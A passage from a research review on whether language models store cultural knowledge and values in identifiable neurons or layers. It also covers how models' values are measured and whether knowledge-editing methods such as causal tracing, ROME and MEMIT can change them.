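The tests are also sensitive to different neurons. Masking neurons that help the model write Persian could raise perplexity without affecting multiple-choice answers in English, whereas masking a neuron that stores one fact about Iranian breakfasts could change an answer but would barely change perplexity over 100,000 tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues tested CAPE's neurons on questions, but neither paper reports how masking CULNIG's neurons affects perplexity.

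A third explanation is that CAPE's neurons mostly respond to word patterns typical of a culture's texts, while CULNIG's help recall facts. This draws on several studies that Yamamoto and colleagues cite, which suggest that a multilingual model's early layers convert text in any language into a shared representation, its middle layers process the meaning, and its upper layers turn the result back into words of the right language. Zhao and colleagues' results with pictures fit this explanation, because their entropy method found almost no selective neurons once every question was in English. It remains a hypothesis, since nobody has shown directly what CAPE's upper-layer neurons respond to.

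If it is right, editing those neurons might change how the model writes Persian without changing its advice to Iranian families.

### The same method with different questions

Even CULNIG doesn't always select the same neurons. When Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the BLEnD questions with questions from NormAd, they found 7,989 neurons in Gemma-3-12b, only 1,347 of which were among the original 8,087. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets of that size would share fewer than 100 neurons, but five out of six neurons in the original set were missing from the new one.

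The two sets still had related effects. Masking the NormAd set lowered accuracy on BLEnD from 64% to 47%, although masking the original set lowered it more. Masking both sets, 14,729 neurons in all, lowered it to 35%, only three points lower than masking the original set alone. CULNIG therefore seems to find neurons that matter, but not a unique or complete list of them.

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe reports of plausible explanations for networks whose weights were still random. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses detected apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations. Both culture studies masked random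 neurons for comparison, which tests whether the selected neurons matter more than others, but not whether they matter because of culture rather than language or the format of the question. CULNIG's control questions address some of those alternatives, which makes its results more credible than CAPE's.

### Stored facts or a cultural switch

Culture-general neurons might act as a switch that makes the rest of the model answer for a particular culture, or each might help with certain facts. A switch would be a convenient target for editing, because changing it could affect answers on many topics at once.

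Yamamoto and colleagues looked at how individual neurons scored on each BLEnD question where the model gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. They expected a neuron that acted as a switch to score positively on most of these questions. The top culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12b scored positively on only 29%, and those questions covered many countries and topics. A middle-ranked neuron and the lowest-ranked one showed a similar pattern. The top neuron for Iran scored positively on 38% of the questions about Iran, and it also scored highly on some about Azerbaijan.

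The researchers conclude that the neurons represent pieces of knowledge. If 20% to 30% is typical of the whole set, an average question draws on roughly 1,600 to 2,400 of the 8,087 neurons, in a different combination each time. Changing how the model treats a culture would then require adjusting many small contributions.

But the check covered only a few neurons, and the top one doesn't fit the conclusion well. It belongs to an attention head's query, which helps determine which earlier tokens the head reads from. Yamamoto and colleagues themselves associate attention with processing context and MLPs with recalling knowledge, so this neuron might help the model find the relevant words in certain questions without storing any facts about a culture.

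The results also don't rule out a switch made of many neurons. Veselovsky and colleagues' steering vectors behave somewhat like one, since a vector made from questions about names also improved answers about cities. A model could store cultural facts across thousands of neurons and still have a direction that influences which country's facts it uses. In that case, masking neurons and steering would affect different parts of the same process.

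### Whether a neuron is the right unit

Zou and colleagues have a more basic objection to the search for culture neurons. They argue that, because of superposition, a single neuron often mixes several meanings, including abstract cultural knowledge and superficial word cues. Masking it would then damage unrelated abilities, and two methods could disagree because each detected a different part of the mixture. They use SAE features instead, but acknowledge that an SAE can lose information when it reconstructs activations and can split one cultural concept into several features. They base their objection on earlier research and did not test the neurons that CAPE or CULNIG selected.

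In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges that earlier research, arguing that most neurons are understandable on their own. He treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

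Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, such as whether to group closely related idioms in two languages. That choice makes little difference to his argument but matters a great deal for research on culture. A neuron that responds to a Persian proverb and its English equivalent may have a single job by his standard, but researchers trying to separate culture from language would need to know that it responds to both.

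The technical companion to his essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also raises a problem for CAPE. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero in the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are near either extreme, though they accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. CAPE counts every activation above zero equally, so much of what it counts may have almost no effect on the model's output.

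Others are less convinced that neurons make models easy to understand. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each needs per token to keep its error within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The larger figure is about 20 times the number of culture-general neurons CULNIG found in the largest model. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, it would be difficult to trace how so many of them combine into a piece of advice. The study did not test the 90% estimate.

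A neuron with a clear meaning can also be risky to edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so masking the neuron to change one answer could affect the other.

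The same could happen with culture. A neuron that adds "rice" might help answer questions about both China and Spain, which is one possible reason masking China's neurons also hurt answers about Spain. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to that fact. So even if Zou and colleagues are wrong about neurons mixing meanings, a developer can't assume that a neuron important for one culture is safe to change.

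## Do these components hold values or facts about cultures?

The neurons that help a model answer questions about Chinese food may have little to do with how it weighs obedience against independence. Most studies of culture inside language models test factual knowledge, because researchers can score the answers as right or wrong. Their results apply to values only if the model uses the same components for facts and values, and if its values are consistent enough to locate.

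### Customs, survey answers and the model's own leaning

The question "What do primary schools in Ethiopia usually serve for lunch?" tests whether a model can correctly identify a custom. Anyone who went to school there can say which answer is right.

The prompt "You are a person from South Korea. On a scale from 1 to 10, how important is God in your life?" tests whether a model can report what a population values. This is a factual question because the correct answer is whatever South Koreans said when surveyed. A model can answer it correctly and still give South Korean users the same advice it gives everyone else.

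The dilemma about the ten-year-old who wants to leave the school club her father chose has no right answer. If the prompt names no country, the choice shows the model's own leaning, meaning only how its answers tend to go. Setting the story in Cairo would change the test, because the model could then use learned information about Egyptian families.

| What the questions test | Studies |
|---|---|
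| Customs, names and traditions | Yamamoto and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Chelombitko and colleagues, Veselovsky and colleagues, Khanuja and colleagues |
| What a named population values or accepts | Yamamoto and colleagues (in two further tests), Zou and colleagues (mixed with customs), *The Culture Within* |
| The model's own leaning | Dang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (a small pilot) |

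Namazifard and Galke's perplexity test doesn't fit any of these rows. Their texts turn every possible answer to a survey question into a statement, so predicting them well doesn't show which answer a model tends to give. The other researchers who masked neurons tested knowledge, while those who tested the answers a model itself tends to give steered it along directions. The evidence for a small set of culture neurons therefore comes from different questions than the evidence that an intervention can change a value.

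### Masking neurons and testing etiquette and survey answers

Yamamoto and colleagues come closest to testing values at the level of neurons. They used questions about customs to find culture-general neurons, then masked those neurons and tested the models on two benchmarks that involve values. In NormAd, a model reads a short story about everyday life and judges whether a character's behaviour fits the norms of a named country. In WorldValuesBench, the model answers WVS questions as a person from a named country.

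WorldValuesBench compares the model's answer with the most common answer in a given country. Suppose the most common answer is 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the model answers 5, which is three points away. The farthest possible answer is 1, which is seven points away, so the model scores 1 − 3/7, or 57 out of 100.

The table shows each score before and after masking, with the average for random neurons in brackets. Guessing would score 33.3 on NormAd and 49.9 on WorldValuesBench.

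| Model | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 58.5 → 52.0 (57.6) | 64.1 → 58.5 (64.0) |
| Gemma-3-27b | 58.8 → 52.3 (57.2) | 64.5 → 61.0 (62.1) |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 49.0 (56.3) | 65.2 → 60.7 (64.5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 → 37.7 (43.9) | 64.1 → 51.7 (61.6) |
| phi-4 | 59.7 → 51.8 (56.4) | 65.0 → 66.5 (61.8) |
| Falcon3-10B | 55.3 → 48.8 (54.1) | 58.0 → 59.2 (57.4) |

Masking the neurons removed about a quarter of Gemma-3-12b's advantage over guessing on NormAd and 40% on WorldValuesBench, compared with two thirds on BLEnD and 8% on CommonsenseQA. So in this model, the neurons matter for predicting survey answers as well as for recalling customs. The drop on NormAd was statistically significant in every model except phi-4, but on WorldValuesBench it was significant only in Gemma-3-12b, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's large drop is weak evidence about values, because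 masking also badly damaged its general abilities.

In phi-4 and Falcon3-10B, by contrast, masking removed roughly 70% of the models' advantage over guessing on BLEnD, but their survey scores rose slightly. In these two models, the neurons that matter most for customs don't seem necessary for predicting what people value.

Small changes in the survey score are hard to interpret, however, because the scoring favours moderate answers. If the most common answers were spread evenly over a ten-point scale, a model that answered 5 to every question about every country would average about 67, higher than any score in the table. Real surveys also use shorter scales, so the true figure may differ. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle on nearly all of the six value dimensions it examined. Masking could therefore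 raise the score by making answers more moderate, or lower it by making them more extreme, without changing the model's stored facts about any country.

Neurons selected for a single country are even less promising for editing values. Yamamoto and colleagues found that masking them lowered accuracy on customs most for the target country, but they found no clear pattern by country on NormAd. They infer that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values. A developer who edited the neurons selected for Iran would therefore have no reason to expect the model's judgements of behaviour to change more for Iran than for other countries.

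### Whether knowledge and values share neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues nevertheless argue that cultural knowledge and values can share neurons. They base this on their second search in Gemma-3-12b, which used half of the NormAd questions instead of BLEnD. This search found mostly different neurons, so they could mask the neurons that only one search found. The NormAd scores in this table come from the other half of the questions, which they held back for testing.

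| Neurons masked | BLEnD | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 55.4 | 64.1 |
| Found only with BLEnD (6,740) | 51.4 | 51.1 | 62.3 |
| Found only with NormAd (6,642) | 62.2 | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| Found with both (1,347) | 55.2 | 54.1 | 62.6 |
| All of these (14,729) | 34.7 | 47.1 | 54.5 |

Their main evidence is that masking the neurons found only with BLEnD also lowered the NormAd and survey scores. The drop on NormAd may not involve values at all, because a model has to know the local custom to judge whether a guest in a story has been rude, and BLEnD tests that kind of knowledge. The survey score is better evidence, but it fell by only 1.8 points, about an eighth of the model's advantage over guessing.

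The neurons found only with NormAd suggest some separation. Masking them lowered the NormAd score by almost five points but the BLEnD score by only two. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that many of these neurons are irrelevant, because NormAd has fewer and narrower questions for identifying them. Even so, masking them lowered the NormAd score slightly more than masking the BLEnD-only neurons did.

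Survey prediction also seems to be more redundant than recall of customs. Masking the three groups of neurons separately lowered the survey score by a total of 4.3 points, but masking them together lowered it by 9.6. When one group is masked, the others apparently compensate for some of the loss. A search that uses only questions about customs would therefore miss many neurons that help the model predict survey answers.

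The test is evidence that some of the same components hold knowledge of customs and knowledge of what populations value or accept. It doesn't measure the model's own leaning, because every question named a country.

### Values a model is told to hold

WorldValuesBench prompts specify whose values the model should express. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, examined whether models express values through the same parts with and without instructions to do so. The paper covers ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, conformity and self-direction, none of which is tied to a country.

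The researchers collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. They had several open models answer each question twice, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritize a certain value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers used the difference of means between the two groups to compute two steering vectors per value, one for expressing the value without being told to and one for expressing it when instructed.

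In Qwen2.5-7B, both vectors raised scores for the target value on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. The model's own vector raised them by 1.7 points and the instructed vector by 2.2, averaged over the ten values and five languages. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that pointed in the same direction as the other. The remainder of the model's own vector raised scores by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 for the remainder of the instructed vector. In free-form answers, both vectors lost about half their effect after this removal.

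So a study that tells a model which values to hold would find much of what the model uses on its own, along with parts that matter mainly when it follows an instruction. Han and colleagues also found MLP neurons that contribute to both vectors. Increasing these neurons' activations often strengthened a value more than doing the same to neurons tied to only one vector. This is some of the best evidence that particular neurons can influence values and not only facts.

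The vectors might partly represent topics, since an answer about career plans will mention achievement regardless of the model's values. But steering toward power also increased power-seeking on a separate behavioural benchmark, and steering toward benevolence reduced it, which a change of topic wouldn't easily explain.

The instructions named a value, as in "You value Stimulation", so the model didn't have to recall anything about a society. The overlap is therefore between two ways of expressing a value, and it doesn't show whether knowledge of Egyptians' values overlaps with either.

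### Whether there is a stable value to find

A search for a model's values assumes that it has some. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey and measured the probability of each answer letter. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, gave almost the same probability to every answer, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' probabilities varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census data than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

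Many of those questions ask about the respondent's sex, income or health insurance, so a model has no true answer to give. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related problem in opinion surveys, including the WVS, where models tended to look most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. A model that chose obedience at random half the time would seem to have values much closer to Egypt's, where 56% of respondents chose it, than to China's, where 6% did, even though the model didn't favour obedience.

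Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached the more favourable conclusion that large models were generally at least as consistent as people. They used about 8,000 questions to compare models' answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. They scored inconsistency from 0 for identical answers to about 0.46 for a complete reversal. Across related questions on a topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29. They tested people only on paraphrases and related questions, in English, about controversial American topics.

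Models were less consistent on controversial topics, which is a problem for research on values that divide societies. Llama 3's inconsistency score was 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia. The study's design may explain part of the gap, because "yes" meant support in more than 90% of questions on uncontroversial topics, compared with 35% to 82% on controversial ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics.

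Moore and colleagues also found that base models were usually more consistent than instruction-tuned ones. Given the earlier finding about even splits, this may not be a sign of stronger values, because a model that always gives every answer the same probability is perfectly consistent.

Later work found instability in models' decisions too. Khan and colleagues, who had found survey answers sensitive to format, used GPT-4o to rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models which letters they preferred. Requiring the models to give a reason before rating the letters significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. The reasoned ratings may be better, but a researcher trying to measure a model's values would have to decide which ratings reflect them.

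Language can matter as much as format. In earlier work on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, Didenko and colleagues found that a single model's answers often varied more across languages than different models' answers varied within the same language. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) includes an example in which Mistral-7B's support scores differ across four languages.

### Forced choices and token probabilities

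Some researchers think survey questions are the problem. When Dang and colleagues asked such questions directly, Llama refused up to 30% of them, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. They prefer to present dilemmas with two options, label the options with randomly assigned letters, and measure the probability of each letter. This gives a result even when the model would have refused to answer, and it can detect a change in probability, such as from 60% to 70%, that leaves the chosen answer the same.

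Scenario choices appear steadier than reported values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt moderately changed the values that models reported but had little effect on their scenario choices. Reported values and choices correlated at about 0.3 in models and 0.4 in people, so people show a similar mismatch. In a survey of 65 Vietnamese respondents, Dang and colleagues found a significant link between direct answers and scenario choices for only six of ten values.

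Didenko and colleagues also used forced choices to find their fairly stable ranking of models. The ranking held across topics and levels of output randomness, and between English and Russian for the 11 models they tested in both. But they kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or freedom-oriented option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify the options from their wording. A model that tends to choose the second option would look secular and freedom-oriented under every condition, which could make the ranking seem more stable than the models' values are. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its details have been lost.

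This concern is realistic. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings, forced choices and spontaneous answers across 5,144 situations. The position of an option changed how often models chose it in all 17 versions with enough usable data. Models' ratings matched their forced choices better than they matched their spontaneous answers. For models that advise people in ordinary conversation, the weaker match with spontaneous answers matters most.

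Measuring token probabilities doesn't remove the effect of position either, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the preference for option A in those probabilities. Varying the order of the options helps more. The probabilities also don't necessarily predict behaviour. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several ways of measuring a model's values with its ratings of related actions. Didenko and colleagues report that the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3, and that some were negative.

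A model can also answer forced choices consistently without showing a preference it would express if it didn't have to choose. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a method by Mazeika and colleagues that produced answers that were 97% consistent when the two options were swapped. With this method, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a "no preference" option, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair of 11 countries. When they removed that option, its answers again ranked the countries. A researcher who traced the forced answers through the network might therefore find the parts that break ties, and editing those parts might not change the model's advice when it can give a balanced answer.

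### How far results about facts apply to values

Results about customs partly apply to knowledge of what populations value. In three of six models, neurons found with questions about customs also mattered for predicting survey answers. This could help a developer who wants the model to account for Egyptian views when a user mentions Egypt, but the developer would still have to check that the model's advice reflects what it has learned about those views.

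We have much less reason to extend the results to a model's own leaning. Models lean toward some countries by default even when they can describe others fairly well, so the leaning must depend on more than stored facts. It may form while the model works through a particular situation, rather than being a stored setting. That would fit Chetvergov and colleagues' finding that models' internal states encode a completed decision more clearly than the prompt alone.

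A direct test would be to mask the culture-general neurons and then give the model dilemmas that name no country, presenting the options in both orders and also allowing free-form answers. If its choices stayed the same while its knowledge of customs collapsed, the neurons would hold facts about cultures rather than the model's own value leaning. If its choices moved toward an even split, the researcher would need to check whether the model had become more neutral or just no longer understood the dilemmas.

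## Does knowing where culture is stored tell you where to edit?

Even if a developer finds the neurons that a model relies on for questions about Egypt, those neurons, or the layers that contain them, may not be the right place to edit. Research on simple facts suggests that where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will change its answer. Location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove information so thoroughly that it can't easily return. Almost none of this research deals with culture, and most of the evidence comes from facts about landmarks, athletes and invented people.

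### Tracing a fact through the model

The debate began with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs of the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used it on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle".

In the first run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researcher saves the activations at every layer and token. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as they enter the model, which makes "Seattle" much less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores one saved activation, such as the one at layer 15 on the last token of the name, and lets the model continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the model needed. The tracing effect is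 the size of the recovery:

effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 1%, and restoring one activation raises it to 50%, the effect is 49 points, or 55% of the 89 points lost.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, most of the effect came from MLPs rather than attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

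### Rewriting the fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) tests this idea by changing one weight matrix in one MLP. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a memory that links keys to values. The key, k, is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. Multiplying k by W gives the value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key, k*, produces that value:

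W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is a summary of the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it helps the edit avoid disturbing other memories. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by only a fraction of that amount:

fraction = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. An edit therefore takes effect when the text produces a key similar to the one the researcher chose.

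In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, spreads each change over several MLPs. They used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time, up from 26.4% before editing. With ROME, which made the same edits one at a time, the rate was 21.0%.

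MEMIT can change facts, but its success doesn't show that causal tracing identified the right layers to edit, because edits to other layers might have worked just as well.

### Does tracing predict which edits work?

If causal tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 2% to 98% would score 96/98, or 0.98.

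Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but editing the usual layers still changed those facts. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then measured how well they could predict an edit's score. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance in scores between edits by itself. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

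They repeated the analysis with three other editing methods: MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers, with both kinds of fine-tuning limited to small changes. They also tried five editing tasks, in case tracing was more useful for some than for others. The table describes the tasks using the sentence "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose correct completion is "Spain". The ranges in the table cover all four editing methods.

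| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the name | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
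| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

The largest gain came from fine-tuning five layers in the fact-forcing task, which closely resembles causal tracing but has little practical use. Knowing the layer explained 63.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this by 3.2 points to 66.6%, which would shrink a typical prediction error by less than 5%. So a researcher who already knows which layers usually work learns very little from tracing a particular fact. Even in this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

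The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's scores, which left little for tracing to explain. Much of that variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. But tracing did hardly better when Hase and colleagues scored ROME's edits on reworded prompts, where the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance and tracing added 2.4 points.

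The researchers also tried setting MLP outputs to zero instead of using causal tracing, and this also failed to predict where edits would succeed. This is a reason for caution in work on culture neurons, because CULNIG's scores estimate the effect of setting each neuron to zero. The comparison isn't exact, since Hase and colleagues zeroed the outputs of whole MLPs across five layers. They also tested only short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and they caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

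### Why an edit can work in another layer

The residual stream probably explains this. Suppose layers 15 to 17 together add 3 points to "Spain", on the scale that the model converts into probabilities. If an edit at layer 6 leads to 10 extra points for "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden" even though layers 15 to 17 still add their 3 points to "Spain", so the edit overrides the stored fact without removing it.

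Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured in the ROME paper that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Causal tracing finds where information passes through the model during a normal run, but an editor needs to know where a change will influence the answer enough.

Tracing can still help to choose the token. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from a blank answer and fill it in over several steps. Edits to these models also worked best at the last token of the subject, and much less well at later tokens. The best layers overlapped with those that tracing identified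 but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

Some recent studies are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps once the layer is known. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the success rate was 95.2% for editing the layers that tracing selected and 94.8% for editing the last three layers. Tracing had a clearer advantage on one measure of generalization, at 75.0% against 70.9%. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, as in *Moir* (2026).

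### A successful edit doesn't show where a behaviour is stored

Researchers sometimes treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where the edited behavior is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show why this inference is unreliable. They studied truthfulness, which resembles a value more than a single fact does because it has to show up in answers to many different questions.

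The experiment began with the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where probes best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a difference-of-means vector at these heads made the model more truthful, while adding one at 16 random heads usually had little effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and the difference largely disappeared. Edits at random heads were often as good as edits at the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training heads throughout the model. When 24 randomly picked heads were edited one at a time, five worked about as well, although probes did poorly at all five. The chosen heads' only remaining advantage was a slight one on multiple-choice scores.

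This makes it harder to interpret experiments that steer models toward a culture. Some layers may seem to hold culture only because the steering vector was computed from averages at those layers, and a trained vector might work just as well at other layers. Many of these experiments also rely on multiple-choice questions, the only measure on which Wang and Veitch's chosen heads still stood out.

### When the right location does help

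In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that a different kind of localization can improve edits. They distinguish the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that later turn it into an answer, and think causal tracing tends to pick out the second group. Editing those parts can change the answer to one form of a question but leave the model able to use the fact in answering other forms.

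They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained probes on every layer to find where each model retrieved an athlete's sport, and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to make the model associate some of the athletes with a different sport.

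The benefit was clearest when the researchers switched from unfinished sentences, which they had used to train the edits, to multiple-choice questions. On these, edits at the lookup layers produced the new answer much more often than edits anywhere else. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the layers found by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers.

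Guo and colleagues therefore disagree with Hase and colleagues less than it seems. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer to the original prompt, which edits in many places can do, while Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact could still be recovered. Location also mattered less when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every player in one sport, where most methods performed about equally well.

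In both studies, the researchers had to infer where the facts were stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models on the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and let text about each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether existing methods could make the models forget three of the groups.

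Each method's score was the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups more than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A method whose changes were unrelated to location would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights and scored 0.915.

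The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details and then repeatedly questioned them about the details they were meant to forget. The method that used the known location leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was equally resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences. The setup is also artificial because, as the researchers acknowledge, a normally trained model may not store a fact in a fixed set of weights.

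How safely a fact can be edited may depend on how much its representation overlaps with other knowledge, as well as on where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and methods fixed and varied only the model. Unlearning could remove more of the target information from models with less entangled representations, for the same loss of other knowledge. If a model represents Iranian culture and the Persian language together, finding the right layer won't separate them.

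For cultural values, how much location matters therefore depends on the goal. A developer who wants a model to give more weight to obedience in Egypt only needs to override its current leaning. Someone removing a prejudice from an openly available model has more reason to find its source, because further training by other people may bring the prejudice back.

### Why a value is harder to edit than a fact

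ROME and MEMIT represent every fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The usual school lunch in Ethiopia is injera", the subject is Ethiopia, the relation is the usual school lunch, and the object is injera. An editor can use the last token of "Ethiopia" as the key and search for a value that makes the model answer "injera". To check the edit, the editor can reword the question, then ask about school lunches in Kenya to see whether that answer has stayed the same.

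Even this fact fits MEMIT imperfectly, because MEMIT accepts only one object for each subject and relation. An editor can't use it to add that some Ethiopian schools serve injera and others serve something else.

"Obedience matters more than independence" can be forced into the same form, with "obedience" as the subject, "matters more than" as the relation and "independence" as the object. The edit would make the model more likely to complete that sentence with "independence". But the key comes from the word "obedience", which the story about the girl whose father chose her school club need not contain. If no token in the story produces a similar key, the fraction in ROME's formula stays near zero and the edit barely changes the model's advice.

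An editor could instead insert the statement that most Egyptians consider obedience an important quality in a child. The statement fits the required form, but inserting it changes the model's knowledge about Egypt without necessarily changing its advice to Egyptian families.

Describing the value at greater length doesn't solve the problem for these methods either. *Everything is Editable* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT retained only small parts of longer texts. The best layer to edit may also depend on the type of knowledge. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes experiments in which commonsense knowledge appeared more in early layers and encyclopedic facts more in middle ones. A layer that suits a fact about school lunches may therefore be a poor choice for a norm about how guests should behave.

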